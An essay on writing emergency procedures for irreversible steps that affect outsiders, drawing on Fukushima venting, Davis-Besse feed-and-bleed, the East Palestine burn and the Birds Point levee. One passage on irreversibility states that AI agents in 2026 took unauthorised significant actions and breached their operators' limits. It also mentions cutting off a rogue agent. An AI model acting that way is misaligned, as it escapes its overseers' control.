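# Writing emergency procedures for irreversible actions that involve outside parties

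## Emergency procedures, irreversible steps and outside parties

An emergency operating procedure is a set of written steps that a control-room crew follows to bring a plant under control after something has gone wrong. The crew can undo most of these steps, for example by reopening a valve or restarting a pump. It cannot undo a few others, and some of those affect people outside the plant, because they release gas over a town or destroy something that others own or depend on. Whoever writes such a step into a procedure has to decide when the crew should take it and what the crew owes outsiders beforehand. These two decisions conflict because asking outsiders first takes time.

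On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the alternating-current power to Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's east coast. That night, pressure was rising in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Staff had to decide whether to lower it by venting, which means opening valves to let gas out. The gas would carry radioactive material, and people were still living nearby. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Response after the earthquake*, published by TEPCO, the company that ran the station, describes what happened next. At 0:06 on 12 March the station's general manager told staff to prepare to vent, because the pressure was likely to exceed 600 kilopascals, about six times atmospheric pressure. By 1:30 TEPCO had the agreement of the prime minister, the industry minister and the nuclear safety agency. An hour later the pressure was 840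 kilopascals. Shortly before 8:30 staff heard that some residents of the town of Okuma had not yet left, and TEPCO arranged with the prefecture to vent once they had. It confirmed at 9:03 that they had left, and a minute later workers set out for the valves. They opened one by hand, but radiation turned them back from the next. It was about 14:30 before a fall in pressure convinced TEPCO that gas was getting out. At 15:36 there was an explosion in the reactor building.

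Seven and a half hours passed between the government's agreement and the workers' departure, but not all of that time was spent waiting for outsiders. Staff had almost no light, aftershocks and tsunami alarms kept interrupting work in the field, and radiation at the main gate was rising before dawn. TEPCO's timeline doesn't show how early the workers could have reached the valves if Okuma had been empty at 1:30. Not every outsider asked for delay. According to Lincoln Daily News (2011), officials at the prime minister's office began at around 21:00 the evening before to press TEPCO to vent, and at 6:50 the industry minister issued a legal order to do so.

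### Procedures, plans, guidelines and checklists

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "emergency operating procedure" only for disturbances that have pushed a measurement past the point at which automatic protection acts, or past another fixed limit. The National Research Council gives this definition in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Procedures and Guidelines* (2014) and adds that the shift supervisor and the plant manager have command when a crew uses the procedures. The crew follows a pattern that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described in *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985). It checks that the automatic systems have worked, uses a fixed logic to find the right procedure, and follows that procedure until the plant is safe or experts can take over.

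An emergency plan is higher-level than a procedure and sets out which organisations respond, how they learn of the emergency and who does what. Usage varies, however, and in its guidance for state and local authorities near nuclear plants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses "plan" for both the plan itself and the procedures that put it into effect. A duty to warn the neighbours may therefore be in either document, and a control-room crew may have only one of them to hand.

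Once the reactor core starts to be damaged, the crew turns to severe accident guidelines. These are much less specific than emergency operating procedures, because nobody can fully predict how a melting core will behave or how the timing of each action will change it. According to the National Research Council, a crew can respond to symptoms straight away under an emergency operating procedure, whereas under the guidelines, engineers in a technical support centre are expected to help weigh one harm against another. Deciding when to switch from the procedures to the guidelines also takes some judgement. In the United States, as of 2014, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated the procedures, but the guidelines were a voluntary industry programme. After Fukushima, an NRC task force found that some plants had maintained the programme so loosely that inspectors would have recorded multiple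 violations if it had been compulsory.

A checklist is narrower than any of these. It suits a task such as testing a protection system, where the order is fixed and consistency matters most. The IAEA warned in *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power* (1998) that a detailed checklist draws people's attention to individual steps and away from the task as a whole, and that it tends to reduce critical thinking. This is a serious drawback when a step is irreversible. An emergency operating procedure still needs exact steps, but it also needs branches for when an action fails, and a crew that keeps track of the overall state of the plant.

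### From diagnosing the event to reading the symptoms

On 28 March 1979 the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It remains the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the NRC notes in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what they saw and cut back the emergency cooling water that the core needed. Advice on evacuation was also confused, but it was the operators' misreading that changed how engineers write procedures.

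Until then, plants had mostly used event-based procedures. Engineers wrote a procedure for each accident in the plant's safety report. These accidents usually had a single starting cause. The crew had to identify the accident and then pick the matching procedure. If the crew guessed wrong, it followed the procedure for a different accident. The IAEA observed in 1998 that this approach puts tremendous stress on the operator to make the correct diagnosis, and real accidents often combine several failures that no single procedure covers.

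The NRC responded with an action plan in May 1980, requirements that November, and guidelines for preparing the new procedures in September 1982 (*Task I.C*). The aim was to let operators control a disturbance "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event", as the NRC puts it in *Task HF4*. Two decades later, NRC staff included the same requirement in a draft review plan for new applicants (NRC, 2002).

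In a symptom-based procedure, the trigger (the stated condition that requires or permits a step) is something operators can read off an instrument, such as pressure, temperature or water level. They respond to falling cooling water in the reactor without first establishing that a pipe has broken. Writers rank the actions by the threat to three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding of the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. They also supply an alternative in case the main action fails. This approach requires a good deal of analysis in advance, because each plant has to show by calculation that one general set of actions would cope with the worst challenge to each safety function, whatever had caused it.

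The IAEA's 1985 review distinguished three variants of this approach. Symptom-oriented procedures tie each reading to its own action, function-oriented procedures group the readings that bear on one safety function, and state-oriented procedures combine all the readings into a single picture of the plant. The argument for state-oriented procedures is that failures can combine in endless ways but leave the plant in a limited number of physical states. EDF and AREVA, the companies behind the EPR reactor proposed for Britain, adopted them in their pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012). They argued that these procedures also help a crew catch its own mistakes, because the crew keeps reassessing the plant and changes strategy if an error has made things worse.

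Many operators have kept some event-based procedures because a correct diagnosis leads to the best recovery. In one country that the IAEA described, the crew followed the event-based text while a technical adviser watched the overall state of the plant and could order the crew to abandon it. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* accepted the new approach in theory but raised an early concern that quite different accidents may look alike to a crew that watches only a few safety functions. When the NRC began auditing the upgraded procedures in 1984, it found signs that many plants were not developing or using them properly.

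With this change, a crew can justify a step that affects outsiders, such as venting, by a pressure reading alone, even when it cannot yet tell the mayor of the next town what has broken.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible step is an action whose main effects nobody can undo within the time that matters, or can undo only at very high cost. Operators of AI systems can face such steps, as can operators of reactors. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its model weights are the stored numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a long computation that gradually adjusts those numbers. During the run they save copies, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training or return to an earlier version. A test environment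 is a set of computers for trying out models, and it should have no connection to the outside except what the testers allow. Isolation means cutting an AI system off from networks and tools. An AI control incident is an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and breach their operators' limits, as agents did in 2026.

Some steps are physically impossible to undo. After a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, responders used explosives to breach five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a flammable and toxic chemical, and burned the contents. AIHA (2024), a US association of workplace-health specialists, relayed the official investigators' description of a column of black smoke that grew into a persistent cloud, which probably contained hydrogen chloride and a trace of the toxic gas phosgene. The AI equivalent is erasing every copy of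 a model's weights, since the developer could restore the model from a single surviving backup.

Other steps can in principle be remedied at great expense. Seawater will cool a reactor, but the salt ruins the equipment. At Fukushima Unit 1, the general manager ordered its use only at 14:54 on 12 March, after fire engines had pumped in about 80 tonnes of fresh water. Similarly, a developer that abandons a training run and returns to an old checkpoint can repeat the lost computation if it is willing to pay for it again.

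The irreversible steps that are hardest to notice are those that destroy evidence or remove later options. In the EPR reactor design, a crew changes from emergency operation to severe accident management when the temperature at the core exit or the radiation level in the containment passes a set value. The change itself moves nothing in the reactor, but afterwards the crew cannot go back to the earlier procedures. With an AI agent, wiping the machines it ran on can seem like tidying up at the time. It may well stop the agent, but it may also delete the only logs of which systems the agent entered and who owned them.

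One action can do more than one of these things. Burning the vinyl chloride could not be physically undone, and it also ruled out continuing to monitor the cars' temperature.

### Who stands outside

An outside party is anyone outside the organisation that runs the procedure, such as a regulator, a local authority, a supplier, a customer or the owner of an affected system. These parties matter for different reasons, so a procedure that treats them all alike as "stakeholders" will handle most of them badly.

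Some outside parties have legal power. The Japanese prime minister could order an evacuation, and the industry minister could order TEPCO to vent. Others will be harmed, like the residents of Okuma, who had no say over the valves and good reason to want them kept shut until they had left. Others control equipment the crew needs. TEPCO had to ask a neighbouring utility, Tohoku Electric, for power-supply vehicles. An AI developer may run its models on a cloud company's machines, which only that company can physically disconnect.

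Some outside parties also have useful knowledge. From 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion, and the resulting guidance included opening containment vent lines by hand. The order was security-protected, so Japanese utilities were unaware of some of its content. The National Research Council reports, however, that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had apparently received notice of the requirements. When the rules became public in 2009, the Japanese authorities did not raise them with the utilities. Staff at Fukushima Daiichi later used at least four of the strategies in the American guidance.

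The crew's duty to each party also differs. To notify is to tell someone, to consult is to ask for their view before deciding, and to obtain consent is to wait for their agreement. TEPCO notified the authorities of the pressure readings at Unit 1, and it sought and got the national government's agreement to vent. Its arrangement with the prefecture to wait until the town was empty worked as a hold point, where work stops until a named condition is met or a named person releases it. Any duty to consult or obtain consent also needs a no-reply rule for what the crew does if it cannot reach the outside party or gets no answer in time.

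### Acting too early and acting too late

A crew can take an irreversible step unnecessarily, or wait until it no longer helps. The evidence suggests that burning the tank cars at East Palestine was unnecessary. Railway staff and contractors feared polymerisation, a reaction in which the molecules of the vinyl chloride inside would link together and give off heat, possibly bursting the cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) that the burn was not needed to prevent a tank car from failing. The temperature readings had not indicated polymerisation, and experts from OxyVinyls, a vinyl chloride company, testified that they were certain it was not happening.

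Three days had passed since the derailment, so there had been some time to ask for advice. But the NTSB found that the railway, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors had failed to pass relevant expertise and dissenting opinions to the local incident commander, who made the decision, and that their inaccurate account of the danger had created "unwarranted urgency". *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2024) reports that Ohio's governor and the responders have defended the choice because, on the information they had that day, an explosion seemed probable and imminent. That defence is compatible with the NTSB's finding, since the commander may have decided sensibly on the information he had and still have burned five cars unnecessarily because he was not given the relevant expertise and dissenting opinions.

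Poor coordination can also delay a crew. At Fukushima, TEPCO had the national government's agreement, and later a minister's order, while it waited for word from one town. Each of those conditions is defensible on its own, but a crew that has to work out during an emergency which one governs will be tempted to wait for all of them. An AI company could be tempted to wait in the same way if it is unsure whether it needs a customer's permission to cut off a rogue agent or only has to notify the customer, and the agent would still be at work in the customer's systems.

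Waiting to vent is reversible only for a while, because the hazard continues to develop in the meantime. It is unclear whether earlier venting would have prevented the explosion at Unit 1, but the explosion disabled the hose that workers had laid for seawater and the power supply for injecting boric acid, a chemical that damps the nuclear reaction. Seawater did not begin to flow into the reactor until 19:04, more than four hours after the general manager had ordered it.

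## The trigger: when an irreversible step must be taken

If waiting is safe only for a while, someone has to decide when it must end. A procedure's trigger can settle this in advance by specifying a single measured value or a combination of conditions, or it can leave the decision to the person in charge with a phrase such as "if necessary".

The simplest trigger is a measured value. The Morganza Spillway in Louisiana lets water out of the Mississippi during floods, and its trigger is a flow of 1.5 million cubic feet per second. ENR's *Spillway Opens as Mississippi Floodwaters Flow Southward* reports that it stayed shut during one winter flood because the projected flow was 1.44 million. Someone using such a trigger needs one number and a reason to trust it. Here the number was a forecast, which gives engineers more time to act but can be wrong.

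A trigger that combines conditions protects the crew against acting on one bad reading. But the crew must then check every condition, and each one depends on an instrument that may have failed. They can also easily miss the moment when the last condition is met, because often no alarm signals it.

When a trigger is worded "if necessary", the reader has to decide what counts as necessary, guess whether a less drastic remedy will work, and answer for the result. This wording suits situations that nobody could foresee, which is why severe accident guidelines rely on it. But the reader can nearly always find a decent argument for waiting another minute, because the losses from acting are certain and the harm from waiting hasn't happened yet.

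### Feed-and-bleed cooling at Davis-Besse

In 1985, the Toledo Edison Company ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Hot water from the reactor flows through two steam generators, where it cools by boiling a separate supply of water called feedwater. The plant needs feedwater even after the nuclear reaction has stopped, because the fuel keeps producing heat. If the steam generators boil dry, the reactor water heats up and its pressure rises until relief valves let some of it out. Eventually the water level drops below the top of the core and the fuel overheats.

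Feed-and-bleed cooling is the last resort. Operators pump fresh water into the reactor's cooling system and lock open a relief valve and several vents, so that hot water escapes and carries heat away. They could do all of this from the control room, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a chapter of a training manual. But the escaping water is radioactive and spills into the containment, so the crew would be deliberately breaching one of the barriers between the fuel and the public. They could close the valves afterwards, but the building would be contaminated and the plant could not run. The NRC's investigators expected the cleanup to take days, while NRC staff who later estimated its cost assumed six months.

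Davis-Besse shows how a trigger works when no outside party has to agree to the step. Under an emergency procedure Toledo Edison had introduced that January, a crew without feedwater had to start feed-and-bleed once both steam generators were "dry". A steam generator counted as dry when its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or when its water level was below 8 inches. After a normal shutdown, the readings would be 1,010 pounds per square inch and 35 inches.

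### Twenty minutes without a clear reading

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the early morning of 9 June from plant records and interviews.

| Time | What happened in the plant | What the crew did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1:35 | One of two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down 30 seconds later, and valves then closed that carried steam to the other pump. | The assistant shift supervisor began reading the emergency procedure aloud. |
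| 1:40 | Main feedwater stopped flowing. | An operator decided to start the auxiliary pumps before the automatic system did. |
| 1:41 | He pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut both steam generators off from the auxiliary supply. Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and tripped. | The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, but the valves stayed shut. |
| 1:44 | Nothing in the control room could restore feedwater. | Staff ran to the pumps and valves. |
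| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators now met the definition of dry, so the procedure required feed-and-bleed. | Nobody in the control room realised it. |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric pump, the startup pump, began to supply one steam generator. | The assistant shift supervisor had opened its four valves and put back its fuses. |
| 1:53 to 1:55 | Both auxiliary pumps began to deliver water. | The reactor's temperature peaked and then fell. |

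The crew missed the trigger at 1:48:51 because they had no good way to tell when it was reached. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so nobody could read 8 inches on it accurately. The control room had no recorder for steam generator pressure, so an operator who saw 960 had to remember whether it had been higher a moment earlier. A computer display would have shown the trends in both level and pressure, but both of its channels were already out of order before that night, and NRC rules did not require the display to work. The procedure's alternative was to plot the readings by hand, which the investigators considered impractical.

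The trigger was exact on paper, but acting on it therefore became a matter of judgement. An operator saw the water leaving the reactor reach 591°F, about 40 degrees above normal, and twice suggested feed-and-bleed to the shift supervisor. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if no auxiliary pump was supplying water within a minute. The supervisor held off because he believed that his staff were about to get the pumps going. He had confidence in feed-and-bleed if "it comes to that", but he called it "a pretty drastic step" and told the NRC that he had wanted to wait until the procedures required it, although the plant had already reached that point.

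### What the investigators blamed

The NRC's investigators counted the missed start as an operator error and attributed it to the poor instruments, the supervisor's belief that feedwater would soon be restored, and his reluctance to spill radioactive water into the containment. They expected operators at other plants to hesitate similarly, looking for milder options and checking again before they acted. They concluded that any procedure containing such a step should allow for this reluctance through "precise and clear instructions".

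The delay did no damage, since water began to flow less than three minutes after the crew should have started. A better trigger would not have prevented any of the night's twelve malfunctions, which the investigators traced mainly to Toledo Edison's careless upkeep of its equipment. In *Davis-Besse* (2005), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, Lochbaum also blamed the NRC for accepting the company's promises to fix known faults. Both explanations fit the failed pumps well. The trigger explains a narrower failure, in which a trained crew with the right page open passed the point of decision without noticing. The wording was only half of that problem, because the same numbers would have worked with a gauge that showed them.

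The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 122* reports that risk studies had typically assumed crews would fail to use feed-and-bleed successfully in one or two cases out of a hundred. After Davis-Besse, the agency's staff thought one in ten was more realistic for most accidents, though they acknowledged that this was a judgement. They also raised the assumed failure rate to one in two for a rarer and more stressful kind of accident. These changes added about 3 core meltdowns per 100,000 years of reactor operation to their estimate, and the staff gave the problem high priority.

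They also compared the costs of the two possible mistakes. Averting meltdowns was worth about $1.2 million per plant over its remaining life. Unnecessary uses of feed-and-bleed would cost about $400,000, even if half of all uses were unnecessary and each cleanup lasted six months. On these rough figures, starting feed-and-bleed too readily costs less than starting it too late, the opposite of what the supervisor felt that night.

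One suggestion was to start feed-and-bleed when the water leaving the reactor reached a set temperature. The crew could read that temperature, so they would not have had to judge whether the steam generators were dry. But a trigger of 591°F would probably have come about three minutes after the one the crew missed, because that temperature was still 588.6°F in one of the two cooling loops at 1:51:42. A trigger that is easier to read can also come later, unless the writer sets it low enough.

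The NRC closed the issue without adding any requirements. Its staff reasoned that since Three Mile Island, plants had adopted new emergency procedures that included the reactor makers' advice on feed-and-bleed, and that the agency was already reviewing and inspecting those procedures. This left it to the industry to set clearer triggers. By 2008, students using the NRC's training manual were expected to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use feed-and-bleed.

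### The latest safe start

The supervisor had no clock time after which he had to stop waiting. A procedure writer can work one out in advance:

latest safe start = time of damage − time to coordinate − time to execute − margin

Time to coordinate covers every call and decision that has to come before the first action. Time to execute runs until the step takes effect, which may be well after someone throws the last switch. The margin allows for slow responses and wrong estimates. The result is the time by which someone must make the first call.

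The Davis-Besse figures below come from a draft calculation by Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's maker, which the NRC's investigators used. The figures are in minutes after the loss of all feedwater. Ten of the minutes are assumptions made here for illustration.

| Quantity | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time of damage: the core starts to emerge from the water | 37 | Babcock & Wilcox |
| Time to coordinate | 3 | Assumed: one telephone call and a decision |
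| Time to execute | 9 | 2 assumed for the switches, plus 7 for the water to take effect |
| Margin | 5 | Assumed |
| **Latest safe start** | **20** | 37 − 3 − 9 − 5 |

Feedwater stopped at about 1:40, so the crew had to begin by 2:00. Babcock & Wilcox had found that the core would stay covered if, at 30 minutes, operators opened the relief valve, started a pump that adds water to the reactor, and ran the startup pump. The seven minutes for the water to take effect are the difference between 30 and 37 minutes.

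That last condition matters a great deal because, without the startup pump, feed-and-bleed begun at 30 minutes failed in every case the company calculated. At best, it delayed the uncovering of the core until a little over an hour into the event. Toledo Edison had removed the pump's fuses in January, and operators who had practised getting it running needed 15 to 20 minutes. The assistant shift supervisor got it running in about four. Until he did, the true deadline was earlier than 2:00, and nobody had calculated by how much. The operators and their managers believed they had half an hour, based on an analysis that depended on the same pump.

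There are other uncertainties in both directions. The seven minutes are based on a realistic estimate of the heat from the fuel. On a more pessimistic estimate, feed-and-bleed at 30 minutes had only a 50-50 chance of success, even with the startup pump and two pumps adding water. But the calculation assumed full power, whereas Davis-Besse had been running at 90% and still had some feedwater for about five minutes after the shutdown.

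The answer can be roughly checked against the investigators' estimate that, without feedwater, the reactor water would have reached 623°F about 20 minutes after the loss. Above that temperature, lowering the pressure enough for the high-pressure injection pumps to work would have made the water boil in the core. The match with the table's 20 minutes is partly luck, because many of those minutes are assumptions, but it suggests that 2:00 is not unreasonably early.

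The written trigger at 1:48:51 came about 11 minutes before this deadline. A trigger should come before the deadline because a crew needs some time to notice it. The supervisor's wait fell within those 11 minutes, although he had no way of knowing this.

The calculation also shows how the time needed for outside consent affects the latest safe start. If the crew had needed 15 minutes to consult somebody instead of three, the latest safe start would have been 1:48, just before the trigger was met. A writer who gets a result like this has to obtain the consent before any emergency, set an earlier trigger, or drop the consultation, because telling the crew to hurry won't solve the problem.

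### A levee with a number attached

Acting at Davis-Besse would have harmed mainly the company, but at the Birds Point-New Madrid floodway in Missouri it harmed neighbours. The floodway is 130,000 acres of farmland that the US Army Corps of Engineers can flood by blowing up a levee, to lower the rivers at Cairo, Illinois. Congress authorised this use in 1928, but before 2011 the Corps had flooded the land only once, in 1937.

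The trigger was a reading on the river gauge at Cairo, but reports differ on the number. ProPublica says that the Corps' guidelines allowed it to open the floodway at 58 feet if a further condition about the levee system was met. During the flood, the Southeast Missourian's *If word comes, Corps of Engineers ready to blow levee* gave the activation level as 61 feet. Both can be right if the Corps was allowed to blow the levee at 58 feet and expected to at 61. A commander and a farmer might then disagree about whether the river had reached "the trigger".

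In the last days of April 2011, the Corps kept two barges of explosives waiting at Hickman, Kentucky, because the forecast had improved slightly. Forecasters expected the river to peak at 60.5 feet, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Corps explains process, impact of breaching Birds Point levee*. That Friday a federal court refused a state's request for a temporary order to stop the plan, and on Saturday an appeal court declined to intervene. The gauge then stood at 59.19 feet, and the barges were ordered up to Birds Point. Major General Michael Walsh, who was in command, was deciding day by day based on the gauge, the weather forecast and how fast the river was rising.

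By Monday 2 May the river had reached a record 61.1 feet, well above the peak forecast a few days earlier, and was still climbing. The public warning came through the press. Officers had explained the plan at a news conference in nearby Sikeston the week before. On Monday, according to Southeast Missourian's *Flood of 2011 anniversary*, Walsh announced that the operation would start at 9 pm. The explosives went off at 10:03 pm, about two days after the order to move the barges. USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach* reports that the river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour. The water destroyed a small community inside the floodway, according to Southeast Missourian's *Birds Point breach unlikely, but plans put in place just in case*.

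Writing the number down beforehand did not remove the reluctance. ProPublica argues that the Corps lost several critical days and that the delay caused millions of dollars of avoidable damage. Its account, republished by Truthdig as *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City*, draws on the Corps' own history of the flood. Walsh at one point put off an important step, against his advisers, because he feared how residents, reporters and politicians would react. The Corps replied that its discussions had been about preparing the floodway and never about whether Walsh would go ahead. Defense Media Network quotes a supporter who praised his "delayed and deliberate approach".

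The Corps' reply is consistent with the criticism, because preparation takes time. A commander who is sure to act at 61 feet can still act late by hesitating over the barges at 59 feet. Moving and loading explosives counts toward the time to execute when calculating the latest safe start, so it needs its own, earlier trigger.

### When events don't fit the threshold

One objection to all fixed thresholds is that the writer has to imagine the emergency in advance. During the 2011 flood, the historian John Barry warned that "you can't always go by gauge readings" (St. Louis Public Radio, *Will record flood of '11 lead to changes in Mississippi River management*, 2011). He was talking about comparing the size of floods, but a trigger that relies on one gauge has the same weakness. A threshold can also stay in force after the reasons for it have changed. Cairo had more than 15,000 people when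 engineers were planning its flood protection in the 1920s, according to *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), a Corps information paper. By 2011 it had 2,800, and the Corps was still weighing the town against the same farmland.

Davis-Besse partly supports the objection. Nobody had planned for twelve malfunctions in half an hour, and the NRC's investigators concluded that detailed step-by-step instructions are impractical for accidents outside the plant's design. A man who knew which valves to open saved the plant. Yet the same investigators wanted more precise instructions for feed-and-bleed, and the two conclusions are compatible. The crew needed freedom over how to get water back, since nobody could have listed every way of losing it, but they also needed a firm rule about when to stop trying. "No feedwater and two dry steam generators" describes that point whatever has broken.

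A writer can keep the threshold but explicitly allow the supervisor to depart from it, much as US rules let senior operators depart from a plant's licence in an emergency. The procedure should treat early and late departures differently. If a supervisor acts before the threshold because the situation is plainly worse than the writer expected, the likely result is an unnecessary cleanup. If he may also wait past the threshold whenever he sees fit, the trigger again amounts to "if necessary", and he will delay because he is reluctant to act.

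Permission to wait therefore needs a condition and a time limit. For Davis-Besse, the instruction might have read: "Start feed-and-bleed when both steam generators are dry, or when you cannot tell whether they are. The shift supervisor may wait if staff at the pumps report that water is about to flow, but no later than 20 minutes after feedwater was lost." The supervisor could still have waited as he did on 9 June, but he would have had to ask the staff at the pumps about their progress, and to start feed-and-bleed at 2:00.

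## The order of steps: preparing, warning, then committing

A trigger sets when a crew must take an irreversible step. Before then, somebody has to find the equipment, warn the neighbours and check that the step will do what it should. If the procedure makes each task wait for the one before, their times add up and preparation has to start earlier. Overlapping the tasks where possible gives the crew more time without changing the trigger.

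Writers can control the order of steps in several ways, all of which are needed for containment venting. They can give a step a precondition, which must be true before the step is safe or will work. They can insert a hold point, or mark tasks that may run in parallel because neither needs the other's result. For critical steps, where a mistake does serious harm before anyone can correct it, they can require an independent check by someone who is not carrying out the step. They can also set an abort criterion, which defines when the crew should stop something it has already begun.

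### What venting does

In a boiling-water reactor like those at Fukushima Daiichi, the containment has two connected parts. The drywell surrounds the reactor, and the suppression chamber holds a pool of water that condenses escaping steam. If nothing cools the pool, steam builds up and the pressure rises. Crews can then vent the containment, usually through a tall stack.

Venting steam from the containment lowers its pressure, which protects it from bursting, and carries heat away. The lower pressure also lets weak pumps, such as those on fire engines, push water into the reactor once its own pressure has fallen to the containment's. Venting can also remove hydrogen, an explosive gas that forms when the fuel's hot metal cladding reacts with steam.

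In most severe accidents that call for venting, the gas is mainly steam. If the fuel is damaged, the gas also carries radioactive material. Crews prefer to vent from the suppression chamber because the gas there has already passed through the pool, which traps some of that material. Crews can close the valves afterwards but cannot recover any gas or radioactive material that has escaped.

### How American guidelines order the steps

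The owners of boiling-water reactors in the United States wrote a common set of guidelines, which each plant turned into its own procedures. The NRC reviewed the fourth revision in *Safety Evaluation of "BWR Owners' Group – Emergency Procedure Guidelines, Revision 4"* (1988). An earlier revision had allowed venting without a detailed analysis of the right pressure, so NRC staff had set an interim limit of twice the containment's design pressure. Under the fourth revision, each plant calculated its own limit as the lowest of four pressures:

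- the highest that the containment structure can withstand
- the highest at which the containment's vent valves will still open and close
- the highest at which the reactor's relief valves will open and stay open
- the highest at which the valves that vent the reactor vessel will still open and close

In most plants, the relief valves were designed for a lower containment pressure than the containment structure could withstand, and a crew that cannot open them may be unable to prevent a meltdown. Many plants had therefore decided to vent at or below the design pressure.

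Before the pressure reaches the limit, operators must, "irrespective of the offsite radioactivity release rate, vent the primary containment". If necessary, they override the automatic signals that hold the vent valves shut. The step applies wherever the neighbours are, so any duty to warn them has to come from the emergency plan. NRC staff accepted this step because they thought the alternative to a controlled release was an uncontrolled and probably larger one.

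Operators try the milder measures first, starting with the normal pressure controls. They then spray water into the suppression chamber, and after that into the drywell, where the water may damage electrical equipment. If that fails, they lower the reactor's own pressure before venting. Several steps have preconditions. For example, sprays do nothing if the pool has risen over the nozzles, and operators vent from the drywell only if they cannot use the suppression chamber. They open small vent paths before large ones and stop once the pressure will stay below the limit without venting.

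Operators do much of this in parallel. They work through the six sections of containment control, which cover matters such as temperature, pressure, water level and hydrogen, while following a separate guideline for the reactor. NRC staff thought this was manageable because containment readings in simulator trials at several plants had changed slowly enough for operators to keep up.

The fourth revision also swapped two steps. Previously, operators had to try the sprays before venting, even if that meant taking the only working pump away from the reactor. Now they vent first and divert water from the reactor only if venting fails. Spraying is easier to undo than venting, but letting the core melt for lack of water is worse than doing either. The rule "reversible steps first" therefore holds only if the reversible step leaves enough water, people and time for the others.

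The NRC recognised that earlier venting had drawbacks. If operators vent before they have to, another system may recover soon afterwards, and the release will have been unnecessary. A vent pipe too weak for the pressure could burst inside the reactor building and keep workers out of it. NRC staff still regarded venting as a last resort and wanted each plant to set its limit as high as it reasonably could.

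Japanese utilities put more weight on delaying venting than American ones did. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), by the US industry body the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), compares the two approaches. American crews had to start venting before the containment reached its design pressure, and the shift manager made the decision. In Japan, once the fuel was damaged, the pressure could rise to about twice the design pressure before venting, and the head of the station had to approve it. Tests on scale models had suggested that containments could survive more than twice their design pressure. INPO concluded that the Japanese strategy had not adequately allowed for hydrogen leaking out at such pressures well before the containment broke.

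### Checking the replacement first

Another kind of ordering error occurred at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3. At 2:42 on 13 March, operators shut down a steam-driven pump that was supplying water to the reactor, because they feared it would break. They expected to open the relief valves and switch to a low-pressure pump. The valves' indicator lamps were lit, but the batteries were too weak to open the valves. The pressure rose, and the reactor got no water for more than six and a half hours.

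Staff at Fukushima Daini, a sister station about 10 kilometres away, made similar changes in the safer order, confirming that the replacement worked before they gave up the original. A TEPCO employee quoted in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, part of the 2012 final report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, calls this "the very natural thing to do". The committee judged the Unit 3 response inappropriate even after taking into account that Daini still had outside power and its staff were under less strain. In the Unit 3 crew's defence, INPO notes that the pump may have been delivering hardly any water by then, and that shutting it down was consistent with their training. It recommends considering whether to let such a pump run until it fails, since protecting equipment is pointless if the core melts without it.

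The operators had discussed the change with colleagues in the station's emergency response centre, but the centre's key decision-makers were not involved. Something similar had happened at Unit 1 on the first evening. Its isolation condenser, a tank of water that cools reactor steam without pumps, was the only cooling system the crew could still hope to use. An operator opened the condenser's valves at 18:18 and closed one at 18:25, after steam stopped coming out of the exhaust. Senior managers still believed the condenser was running and worried more about Unit 2.

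Closing the valve was easy to reverse, but it was a critical step because nothing else was removing heat. An independent check would have required little more than a call on one of the two hotlines to the emergency response centre. The check might not have saved the core. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) presumes that the condenser had lost almost all its function when the tsunami arrived. But managers would at least have known that Unit 1 was the more urgent problem.

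### Preparing without committing

At Unit 1, gas leaving the suppression chamber had to pass through one of two air-operated valves, one small and one large, then through a motor-operated valve and a rupture disk, a plate designed to burst at a set pressure, before it reached the stack. The crew could therefore have opened the motor-operated valve without releasing any gas, as long as both air-operated valves stayed shut.

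At Unit 1, opening the motor-operated valve was preparation, as was finding drawings, estimating radiation doses or fetching a compressor. Opening an air-operated valve was the commitment, because the pressure was already high enough to burst the disk. If a procedure treats "vent the containment" as a single step, a crew told to wait until the neighbours have left may put off all of it. Splitting the step lets the crew do everything except the last part while people are leaving, and lose little by stopping there if another system recovers.

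The writer has to find out exactly which step commits the operators to a release, which may come before the release itself. At Unit 2, operators lined up the vent valves early, before radiation made the area hard to enter. The pressure was still too low to burst the disk, so no gas got out. But from then on, rising pressure could have started the release without anyone making a further decision, whether or not the neighbours had left.

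Unit 2 never vented successfully, even when the pressure rose above the disk's setting. The explosion at Unit 3 had damaged much of the equipment workers had set up for venting. Because preparations can be undone while a crew waits, the procedure needs a quick check of the prepared equipment just before the crew commits.

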